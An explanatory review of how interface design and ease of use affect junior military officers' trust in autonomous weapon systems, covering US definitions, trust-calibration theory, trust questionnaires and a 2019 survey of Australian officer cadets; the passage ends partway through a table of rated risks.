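# Military officers' trust in autonomous weapon systems: the part played by interface design and ease of use

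## Autonomous weapons, the officers who supervise them, and what trust means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack a target without further human input. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, chiefly to hunt radars or to shoot down missiles faster than a crew could. Cheaper drones and better image recognition are now giving small ground units the same ability. The leader of such a unit is usually a junior officer, meaning someone newly commissioned, such as a lieutenant with a platoon of about thirty soldiers. That officer must decide how much to rely on the weapon. The decision may depend on how well the weapon performs, how much the officer can see of how it works, whether there is time to stop it, and how easy it is to use.

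Armed forces are starting to define jobs for people who will work with autonomous systems. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the US Defense Department wants a new command for drones and robots to begin work by October 1, 2027, and it set December 4, 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics. The plan covers all unmanned systems, many of which never choose a target, so it does not show how many lieutenants will command weapons that do.

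### Which weapons count

The most widely used definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 version used "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the meaning hardly changed, because the new text defines an operator as a person. The department classifies a missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by a soldier as semi-autonomous, because the missile did not select the target.

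Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe these weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles until it has a target, then dives and explodes. In its earlier versions, an operator flew it and chose the target, giving up control only for the final dive, when the guidance could keep following that target even if the radio link failed. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in after launch. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for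 enemy radars and destroys the ones it finds.

These examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which roughly matches the first two phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive explained that the Altius's operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. The hardware did not change, so officers using the same drone could have quite different jobs, depending on their unit's rules.

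The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear when the target is a group. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets, or whether the commander who approved the original strike is responsible for what follows.

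US policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. Before the policy was revised in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that it did not even contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, if the weapons attack objects and not people. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

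A decision-support system is software that advises a person, who still makes the decision. For example, it might merge the feeds from several sensors and display a list of recommended targets on a screen in a headquarters. US Senator Gallego's (2026) letter to the Pentagon about harm to service members listed autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of such software as three separate possible causes.

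The separation matters here because much of the evidence about soldiers and AI concerns advice. Few officers have commanded an autonomous weapon, and Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive one without a human supervisor. The literature on trust in these weapons therefore contains little data. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) searched five scientific databases and analysed 45 articles, classing more than half as position papers and only three as surveys.

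Some of what researchers learn from studying machine advice should also apply to autonomous weapons: how readily people defer to a machine's judgement, how they react after it makes a mistake, and what they take from an explanation. But inattention has the opposite effect, since no strike happens if an officer ignores a recommendation, while a strike goes ahead if the officer ignores an autonomous weapon. Disagreeing with advice takes no special effort because the officer has to make a decision anyway, whereas disagreeing with a weapon means noticing the problem and acting before it fires. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about trust from experiments on advice, but much less about supervision.

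In practice, the two kinds of system may become hard to tell apart. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person who approves recommendations too quickly to check them is the decision-maker only in a formal sense. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the whole chain of software from detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

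### What the junior officer does

Officers had to answer for other people's fire long before autonomous weapons existed. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. The sources had all agreed and were all wrong, so adding more sensors would not necessarily prevent such a mistake. Ramos thinks that AI which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but would not let a machine make the decision in close ground combat.

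An autonomous weapon changes the work of the officer who leads that platoon. The officer authorises the weapon, deciding whether to switch it on, where, against what and until when. The officer also briefs the platoon on which ground the weapon covers, so that no patrol returns through it. While the weapon runs, the officer monitors it, directly or through a soldier at the console, and intervenes if something looks wrong. Afterwards, the officer answers for the result.

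Officers must make much of the judgement about an autonomous weapon when they activate it. Devitt (2023) observes in *Meaningful Human Command* that such a system, by definition, acts for some time without human intervention. Whereas Ramos approved one burst of fire at one place, an officer who activates an autonomous weapon approves whatever it will do during that time, including attacks on targets that nobody has seen yet. Devitt also writes that people can be fairly blamed only if they had the freedom, knowledge and capability to decide, and could have foreseen the consequences. An officer who cannot know that a sensor fails in the dark meets those conditions poorly. This is why a rule requires the U.S. Department of Defense to train commanders as well as operators to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

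An operator controls one system, or a few, and needs to know what each is doing now. Generals fit the weapons into plans, keep their use within what senior officials have approved, and see results as reports and totals. The lieutenant is close enough to the weapon to stop it but also has a platoon to run, a radio to answer, and perhaps a casualty to move. Often the lieutenant will see the screen only in glances, or hear about it from the soldier who is watching. A laboratory study in which participants only watch a display gives them an easier task than the lieutenant's.

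### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Suppose that a platoon holds a position overnight and that a sentry weapon guards the approach. The weapon has cameras, a gun and software that sorts whatever approaches into attackers and others. It fires on the attackers unless someone stops it. By day it is right 95% of the time. By night its cameras do worse, and it is right 70% of the time. (The weapon and its figures are invented.)

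Those two percentages are the core of the weapon's trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Trust is the lieutenant's willingness to depend on the weapon when something is at stake. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of AI in military command for the British think tank RUSI, finds that most definitions of trust include a sense of vulnerability, and that there can be no trust without risk. On a firing range with blank rounds, the lieutenant can have expectations about the sentry weapon but can hardly trust it. Some philosophers object that trust also presumes goodwill, which a machine does not have. Balis and O'Neill avoid this objection by requiring only positive expectations about how the system will behave, which seems enough for a sentry weapon.

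Reliance is behavior, such as a lieutenant leaving the sentry weapon in automatic mode and going to sleep. It often follows from trust, but not always. A lieutenant who distrusts the weapon may leave it on because the platoon has been awake for thirty hours and nobody else can keep watch. Another may trust it completely but keep it switched off because the rules of engagement forbid its use. Researchers who measure only behavior can therefore mistake exhaustion for trust. If they use only a questionnaire, they cannot tell how officers would act in the field.

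Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the current situation, which may differ from its average performance. If equal numbers of people approach by day and by night, the sentry is right 82.5% of the time overall. A lieutenant who bases trust only on that average will trust the weapon too little by day and too much at night.

The number of errors that misplaced trust adds depends on how accurate the alternative is. Suppose the platoon's own soldiers, with binoculars and night sights, judge 85% of approaches correctly at any hour. If they undertrust the sentry and overrule it throughout the day, they make 15 mistakes in every hundred approaches, ten more than the weapon would have made. If they overtrust it and leave it alone at night, it makes 30 mistakes, fifteen more than they would have made. The lieutenant also needs to know whether the mistakes are attackers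 let through or friendly patrols fired upon, which these totals don't show.

Researchers use "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves to be followed. The second term comes from research on advice, and its nearest equivalent with a weapon is constant overriding. Cools and Maathuis use "automation bias" both for accepting a system's decisions even when they are unjust and for endlessly monitoring or overriding it. Separate names are more useful because the two errors need opposite remedies. Anything that simply makes the lieutenant trust the sentry more at all hours will reduce errors during the day and increase them at night. A study that finds a feature raises trust therefore hasn't yet shown that the feature is good.

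### What a screen can change

An interface is the part of a system, such as its screens, buttons and alarms, that a person uses to see what the system is doing and to control it. People may mean several properties when they call an interface "good", and the example of the sentry weapon helps to distinguish them.

Perceived ease of use is how little effort a person expects a system to demand, while usability is how well people can achieve their goals with it, as measured in use. A lieutenant who sees a tablet with one large switch, marked "armed" and "safe", would expect it to take almost no effort. The tablet may also do well on usability if soldiers in a trial can make the weapon safe within two seconds. But it may prove hard to use if the touchscreen does not respond to gloves, or if its glare gives away the soldiers' position after dark. A questionnaire handed out after a demonstration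 measures only perceived ease of use, not usability. Theories of technology acceptance address why ease of use might affect trust.

Transparency is how fully a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The tablet shows almost none of this. The lieutenant can see that the weapon is armed, but not that it has just classified a figure on the track as an attacker based on a blurred outline. A second screen could be far more transparent by showing the camera picture, a box around the figure, the software's degree of confidence, and the seconds left before the weapon fires. But it might take a week to learn, and a tired officer might find it slower to use than the switch.

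Neither screen affects reliability, which is how consistently the system performs correctly under stated conditions. The sentry is right 95% of the time by day and 70% by night with either display. An attractive display can still make the weapon seem more reliable than it is. A plain warning that accuracy falls after dark would bring the lieutenant's trust closer to the weapon's actual reliability.

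Monitoring capability is the means a supervisor has to follow a system's actions and step in. Designers can easily provide it without transparency, or transparency without it. Suppose that the detailed screen shows events six seconds late and that the sentry fires four seconds after it classes someone as an attacker. The lieutenant will get a full and accurate explanation, but only after the shot. The crude switch gives no explanation, but it is better for stopping a mistake in this case because a soldier who is watching the track with his own eyes can use it in time.

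US policy calls for interfaces that combine most of these qualities. They should be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The policy does not specify which qualities should take priority when they conflict.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean control that lets a person understand, direct and answer for a use of force, but they disagree about how much control that takes. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt summarises, wants effective supervision with time to intervene and switch the weapon off. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out the lieutenant's sentry. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security,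 its mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. Devitt finds the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and would place much of the control before the mission. Commanders would work through simulations and trials, then set out what the system may do, much as patients leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. Balis and O'Neill doubt that insisting on meaningful human control is still an adequate answer for AI in command, since closer oversight of the technology will not prevent people from misusing it. The dispute affects what a junior officer's screen is for. A picture that arrives six seconds late is a failure of control by the Red Cross's standard, but on Devitt's approach the lieutenant might still be in command of the weapon if the preparation was good enough and included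 a trial in the dark.

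## How theory links ease of use to trust

Two bodies of research bear on whether an easy interface makes people trust a machine. Information systems researchers try to explain why people adopt some computer programs and reject others. They consider ease of use a major factor, but their work developed around office software, where little is at stake. Researchers who study automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, address trust directly and treat ease of use as one influence among many.

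### The technology acceptance model

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed that two beliefs, perceived ease of use and perceived usefulness, largely decide whether people use a system. Perceived usefulness is how much a person expects the system to help with the task. This became known as the technology acceptance model. Davis wrote six questionnaire items for each belief and tested them in two studies, with 152 users and four programs in all.

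In the first study, how much people said they currently used a program had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In the second study, people predicted their future use, and the correlations were 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use. Squaring the first study's correlations shows that usefulness can account for about 40% of the differences in reported use, and ease of use for about 20%. These shares may overlap, so they can't be added together.

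Davis also ran regressions, which estimate what each belief contributes when the other stays the same. They suggested that ease of use may act mainly by making a program seem more useful. On this reading, people use a program because it helps them, and it helps them more if it takes less effort to run. Researchers write the idea as a path formula:

total effect of ease of use on intention = direct effect + (effect of ease of use on usefulness × effect of usefulness on intention)

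The numbers in this example are invented. An effect of 0.5 means that when one quantity rises by one standard deviation, a common unit of spread, the other rises by half of one. Suppose ease of use has a direct effect of 0.10 on intention and an effect of 0.50 on usefulness, and usefulness has an effect of 0.60 on intention. The total effect of ease of use on intention is then 0.10 + (0.50 × 0.60) = 0.40, three quarters of which passes through usefulness. Now suppose the users already know from thorough trials how useful the system is. A better screen barely changes their opinion, so the effect of ease of use on usefulness drops to 0.10 and the total drops to 0.10 + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.16.

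The formula does not show which belief comes first. In a one-time survey, someone who already likes a program may rate it as both useful and easy to use. Davis wrote only that ease of use "may" be a cause of usefulness.

### Voluntary software and weapons under orders

The technology acceptance model explains why people choose to use a technology, but a lieutenant may not have that choice. If the battalion orders the platoon to set up the sentry weapon, the platoon will do so however awkward the tablet is. A researcher who counted how many platoons switched the weapon on would conclude that ease of use made no difference. But the lieutenant still decides how many soldiers to keep on watch beside the weapon, how long to leave it in automatic mode and when to overrule it. A platoon that distrusts the weapon can even obey the order but aim it where no target could appear. Ease of use could affect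 all of these decisions, which differ from the amount of use that Davis's respondents reported.

Usefulness is harder to judge in a weapon than in office software. Someone who types letters all day soon finds out whether a word processor helps. An autonomous sentry weapon may stand for weeks without anyone approaching, so the lieutenant in charge of it has little to go on except the tablet and other people's word. Ease of use could therefore matter more than it does in an office, because it is one of the few things the lieutenant can observe. It could also matter less, if officers judge the weapon by test results.

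Treating effort only as a drawback also overlooks its use as a safeguard. When an autonomous sentry gun fires unless someone stops it, the easiest response is to let it fire. Designers sometimes add effort on purpose, for example by requiring a second press before a weapon arms. Officers might rate that feature poorly on an ease-of-use questionnaire, even though it protects their own patrols.

The original technology acceptance model does not include trust. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) added it for online shopping, where a website is both a piece of software and a customer's point of contact with a company. Ease of use and usefulness describe the software, while the customer's trust is in the seller. The extension shows that one model can include both trust and ease of use, but it was built for shoppers, who can leave a website they dislike and usually risk only money.

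### Trust as a guide to reliance

People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See traced both failures partly to a mismatch between people's trust and what the machines could do. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

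Trust can be defined as an attitude in which a person expects a machine to help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Under this definition, willingness to depend on the machine would be an intention that follows from trust. The difference matters because things other than trust can also affect that willingness.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on information about performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it, such as an automated sentry's accuracy by day and by night. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. If a lieutenant knows that the sentry sorts people by their outlines, the lieutenant can guess that it will struggle in fog, even if nobody has tested it there. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether its present use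 is one they intended. The situation-awareness transparency model, which guides many experiments on displays, is a similar attempt to sort what an operator needs to see.

People can learn these things in different orders. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators read what an automatic controller was for and trusted its purpose before they had seen much of its performance. A new lieutenant who has read the manual and watched a demonstration is in a similar position.

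Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching a machine on also affect whether people intend to use it, and a lack of time can stop them from acting on that intention. Ease of use can therefore affect reliance without changing trust. If an autonomous sentry takes forty minutes to set up, a lieutenant may leave it in its case. If a new version takes five minutes, the platoon will use it more often, even if nobody trusts it more.

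Lee and See also observe that trust tends to matter less in stable hierarchies that follow set procedures. Armies in barracks fit that description, and rules may determine most of what a lieutenant does with the sentry on an ordinary night. Trust should matter more when the rules don't cover a situation and nobody has time to work out what the machine is doing.

Reliance also affects later trust, because people learn about a machine mostly by using it. An officer who ignores a target recommended by a decision-support system can still check afterwards whether the recommendation was right, but one who keeps an autonomous sentry switched off never finds out how well it would have done. If a clumsy interface discourages officers from using a good weapon, they could therefore go on distrusting it indefinitely. Operators also check a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing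 while they miss its occasional faults.

Even when people do see how a machine performs, their trust takes time to catch up. Lee and Moray modelled this in a simulated process plant with an equation that accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. In the simplest version of such an equation, trust moves towards the level that current performance warrants, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

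change in trust per hour = (warranted trust − present trust) ÷ time constant

Suppose the time constant is two hours, another invented figure, and the sentry's accuracy drops at dusk. About 37% of the lieutenant's excess trust remains after two hours, and about 14% after four. Even this decline assumes that the lieutenant sees enough of the sentry's mistakes to learn from them. A notice on the tablet that accuracy has fallen could correct the lieutenant's trust before the first mistake.

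Lee and See give good reasons to expect that an interface can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Cool colours and a balanced layout can make people trust a website. In studies of target detection, more realistic images made people trust the machine's cues more and rely on them more. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Such features can raise trust without improving the underlying system, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

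They also suggest that a simple machine of modest ability may sometimes serve people better than a more capable one they cannot understand. This supports using simpler algorithms, whose limits an officer can learn. A simple screen on top of a complicated algorithm does not offer the same benefit, though it may seem to.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir's model divides trust into three layers, according to where the influences on it come from. Khan and Buck used the model in research for the US Air Force, in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (2019). Dispositional trust comes from the person: some lieutenants are more willing than others to trust any machine. Situational trust comes from the circumstances, such as the danger or how busy the platoon is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, either from its reputation or from using it. Ease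 of use falls under learned trust, along with other design features such as appearance and transparency, which can change how well a system seems to perform.

An experiment by Khan and Buck's team shows that all three layers can play a part before anyone uses the controls. In the experiment, 163 people with no experience of drones each watched one of four videos about a hypothetical drone and imagined operating it. People who learned how the drone worked tended to rate both its ability and its integrity higher, while those who learned how well it performed tended to rate only its ability higher. Participants' willingness to take financial risks and their confidence that the institution behind the drone had safeguards in place also affected the ratings. The experiment could not measure the effect of ease of use, because nobody operated a drone. The same limitation applies to any survey about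 a weapon that the respondents have only read about.

The situational layer also makes it uncertain whether findings about consumer products apply to weapons. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected the field of use to affect trust and noted that earlier studies had not compared fields within a single study. If the same screen design affects trust in a shopping site and trust in an autonomous sentry differently, much of the evidence about attractive layouts will be of little use to weapon designers.

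### What a trust questionnaire measures

The most widely used trust questionnaire came from another project for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues presented twelve statements that people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system".

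Jian and colleagues built the scale from a list of words related to trust, which seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped them sift. Then 120 students rated how closely 96 of these words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 students compared the 30 words that best indicated trust or distrust, judging the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. The scale was therefore based on what students understood by trust, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not yet tested it against what people do with a real system.

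*Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, gave the 2000 version of the scale credit on 6 of 13 criteria. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of the scale's reliability or validity. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements, because the students had rated single words.

Researchers also disagree over how to score the answers. Jian and colleagues found that words close to trust were almost always far from distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted a single dimension poorly and formed two factors, trust and distrust.

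Whether trust and distrust are scored together or separately could matter a good deal for an officer. Suppose one lieutenant gives the sentry a 5 on every statement, favourable or not, and another gives it a 4 on every statement. To produce a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five negative statements, so that a 5 becomes a 3, and average all twelve. The lieutenants' scores are then nearly the same, at about 4.2 and 4.0. Separate scoring gives the first lieutenant 5 for trust and 5 for distrust, and this lieutenant may be confident in the sentry by day and wary of it at night. That view would be accurate, given how the sentry performs, but the single score makes it look like indifference.

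None of the scale's twelve statements is about ease of use, but "I am familiar with the system" comes close. A lieutenant who masters a simple tablet in ten minutes might raise that answer from 4 to 7 and leave the others unchanged. The average score would rise by a quarter of a point, although the lieutenant is no more willing to depend on the weapon than before.

Even on a perfect questionnaire, people's answers would not always match what they do. Khan and Buck had 147 people sort images in an online game with the help of an automatic target detector. The players chose how many images to hand over to the detector, and their pay depended on the combined result. After each round, the detector displayed a message that blamed its errors on itself, its developers or another company's algorithm. A more reliable detector changed both the number of images players handed over and the trust they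 reported. The message's wording changed only the trust they reported, so a researcher who used only questionnaires would have overestimated its effect.

In another experiment by Khan and Buck, 57 people played a game in which they flew a simulated drone and received warnings of possible failures. Half of the players were told after each warning whether it had been true or false. This feedback seemed to reduce their mental workload, but it also lowered their trust. Making a task easier therefore does not necessarily make people trust the machine more. Khan and Buck argue that the lower trust might keep people from relying on the machine too much. However, this would count as calibration only if trust fell mainly among people who received unreliable warnings, and Khan and Buck report a general fall.

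### Three rival predictions

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" to mean any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust, whether by design or not. An easy interface may be an assurance in this sense, but the theories allow for three different answers about whether it is one and whether it gives officers an accurate picture.

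Ease of use may have little effect on trust once officers know how reliable a weapon is. In that case, officers who know from trials how often the sentry is right would trust it equally with a good tablet or a poor one, as in the second set of numbers for the path formula. They might still complain about the poor tablet or use the weapon less because of it.

Ease of use may also affect trust indirectly, because a difficult interface makes it harder to judge how reliable the weapon is. An officer who struggles with menus sees less of what the weapon gets right and wrong. A better interface would then raise trust in a reliable weapon and lower it in an unreliable one. Ease of use could still stop mattering once officers learn how reliable the weapon is from another source, but the interface would be important until then.

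Third, ease of use may raise trust without making the system more trustworthy, as a website's colours and layout can. In that case, an officer would trust the sentry more both by day and by night.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some officers a tablet that is easy to use and others one that is hard to use, and measuring their trust in the sentry by day and by night.

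| How ease of use works | Effect of the easier tablet on trust by day (95% right) | Effect on trust by night (70% right) |
|---|---|---|
| It matters little once officers know the reliability | Little or none | Little or none |
| It reveals reliability that a hard interface hides | Trust rises | Trust falls |
| It raises trust by itself | Trust rises | Trust rises |

The daytime results alone could not show whether the interface informs officers or merely pleases them. To test whether ease of use stops mattering once reliability is known, the experimenters would also have to give the accuracy figures to only some of the officers. Researchers have asked officer cadets how much ease of use matters to them. Asking costs less than running an experiment, but it cannot answer the question, because an officer who trusts a weapon more when its interface is easier to use may sincerely attribute that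 trust to the weapon's performance.

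## The 2019 survey of Australian officer cadets

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee army, navy and air force officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered a questionnaire about armed robots. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt, University of New South Wales researchers at the academy, published most of the results. They concluded that difficulty of use would be less of an obstacle to these officers' trust than concerns about whether a weapon makes its decisions reliably and transparently, and whether the officers can monitor it. This evidence is more direct than theory, but it depends on what cadets said about hypothetical weapons.

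### Why the researchers chose cadets

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) gives several reasons for surveying cadets, who had not yet commanded anyone. Most earlier surveys had questioned civilians, and writers tended to assume that military personnel would be keener on autonomous weapons than the public. The cadets would also soon lead mixed teams of soldiers and robots. Those in the army, for example, were preparing to command an infantry platoon, an air defence unit or an artillery battery. Galliott and Wyatt concede that such young people's opinions may be of limited use for current purchasing decisions, but they wanted to know how the next generation of decision-makers thinks.

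They also argue that if a lieutenant doesn't want to deploy with a robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either, and the platoon may leave it behind regardless of doctrine. This seems plausible, though Galliott and Wyatt questioned no enlisted soldiers. Soldiers might also copy a lieutenant who trusts a robot too much, which could do harm.

Nearly all the respondents (97.6%) were between 18 and 24. About 45% were in the army, 33% in the air force and 22% in the navy. Women made up 26.8% of respondents, compared with 21.5% of junior officers in the Australian forces (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021, *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*). The 2020 article does not give a response rate, and cadets with strong views about robots may have been more likely to answer.

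### Four robots and the willingness to deploy with them

Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". They described four kinds of "potentially lethal robots", each more independent than the last. A human operator controls every function of the first. An operator also controls the second, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. The third uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to use force in predefined areas, and does not need direct human oversight. The fourth imitates human-level decision-making. It sets and completes its own tasks in any environment, needs no human input and learns from its mistakes.

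The table combines percentages from the 2020 article with a few calculated from its counts of respondents, which imply a total of about 812.

| Robot | Willing or somewhat willing | Unsure | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human controls every function | about 94% | about 3% | 3.3% |
| 2. A human controls it, but some functions run by themselves | about 87% | 6.8% | about 6% |
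| 3. It decides how to use force in set areas | 51.7% | 16.6% | about 32% |
| 4. It sets its own tasks anywhere | about 53%, including the unsure | (included at left) | about 47% |

Willingness fell most between the second robot and the third, where the machine begins to make decisions about force. Few cadets were fully "willing" to deploy with either of the more independent robots (15.8% with the third and 13.2% with the fourth). Most of the support for the third came from cadets who chose "somewhat willing".

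The drop is hard to explain because the descriptions differ in several ways at once. The third robot needs less oversight than the second, but its description is also the first to mention using force. The fourth can work anywhere, choose its own tasks and change through learning. A cadet might accept a robot that picks targets within a fenced area but reject one that rewrites its own behaviour, and the answers would not show which feature caused the objection.

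Galliott and Wyatt compare the third robot to a semi-autonomous weapon, but under the US definition it would probably count as fully autonomous, because it can use force without further human input. The invented sentry weapon fits the third description well. The fourth robot can do far more than the definition requires. If the third robot does count as fully autonomous, a slim majority of the cadets were at least somewhat willing to deploy with an autonomous weapon system, as long as someone had set its area and programmed its decisions in advance.

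The wording of the question may also have affected some of the answers. Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with the first robot, which does nothing without an operator. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would object to equipment Australia already uses, such as the remotely operated gun turret on the Bushmaster troop carrier, and suspect that the idea of a lethal robot put them off. If so, the phrase may also explain some of the reluctance about the other three robots.

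An officer may be willing to deploy with a robot without trusting it, since a lieutenant could take one along and keep it switched off. The survey question was also about deploying alongside a robot, which any member of the team does, rather than supervising one or being responsible for what it hits.

### Whether a majority would refuse

Galliott and Wyatt write that "a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy" alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. The figures they give for each service do not support this. For the fourth robot, 41.9% of navy respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, as were 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Since no service had more than half, the three together cannot have had more than half either. Weighting each figure by the size of the service gives the overall share:

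(0.22 × 41.9) + (0.45 × 48.2) + (0.33 × 50) ≈ 47.4%

Unwilling cadets form a majority only if the unsure are counted with them. Galliott and Wyatt count them this way in a note about army cadets and the third robot, where they describe 189 of 365 cadets, almost 52%, as expressing discomfort. That total combines the 14% who were unwilling, the 21.4% who were somewhat unwilling and the 16.4% who were unsure. Without the unsure, it is about 35%. A cadet who ticks "unsure" may reasonably want to know more about the robot, which the survey described in one sentence.

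Nearly half of the cadets (47.4%) leaned against deploying with the fourth robot, and probably only a minority leaned towards it. If as many were unsure about the fourth robot as about the third, about 36% were willing to any degree. The survey cannot settle what most future officers think. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 47.4% would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be just over half.

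Journalists repeated the stronger claim. Government Executive (2020) quoted the "significant majority" and added that frontline personnel were more apprehensive about robots than their commanders were, although the respondents were students and no commanders took part. The Canberra Times reported in *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* that "most" trainee officers were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to serve with the most independent machine. It also described safety as the main reason, given by 80% of them, but the survey found that 83% of all respondents, including many who were willing to deploy, rated safety as an important risk.

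*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a book chapter by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka based on the same survey, sounds much more favourable. It argues that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". That summary fits the answers about the first three robots, but the reports that a majority refused are based on the answers about the fourth. Citations of the survey therefore need to specify the robot.

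The survey also can't show whether future officers are warier than civilians, because no civilians answered the same questions. Galliott and Wyatt mention a 2019 poll in which 59% of 1,000 Australians opposed autonomous weapons, 16% supported them and 25% were unsure. But someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still be willing to deploy with them, or the reverse.

### Differences between the services

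Navy midshipmen were more willing than the others to deploy with the second robot and more often unsure about the third and fourth. Army cadets were the most opposed to the third, with 14% choosing the firmest answer, "unwilling", compared with 9.3% in the air force and 7.8% in the navy. Galliott and Wyatt write that the army had the most opposition in all four cases. For the fourth robot, that can be true only if "unwilling" answers alone are counted, because the air force had a larger combined share of "unwilling" and "somewhat unwilling" answers than the army.

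Some of these gaps are too small to draw conclusions from. The navy group had only about 180 people and the air force group about 270. If they were random samples, the 8-percentage-point gap between them over the fourth robot would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. The army's firmer opposition to the third robot is less likely to be due to chance.

Army cadets were also more likely than the others to rate safety and accuracy as important risks. Galliott and Wyatt connect this with the cadets' future work, since a platoon leader may have to use robots on complicated ground and perhaps against insurgents. They doubt that the culture of each service can explain all the differences, because the cadets had done most of their training together. Cadets who expect to lead soldiers on foot may already picture a robot's mistakes differently from those who expect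 to serve on a ship, but nobody asked them about this.

### What the cadets rated as risks and benefits

The cadets rated how important each of 13 possible risks was to their willingness to deploy. Inaccurate targeting and identification worried them most, with over 86% calling it "important", followed by safety at 83%.

| Risk | Share calling it "important" |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
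| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Accountability | 59.4% |
| Weakened command authority | 53.8% |
| Weakened unit cohesion | 45.4% |

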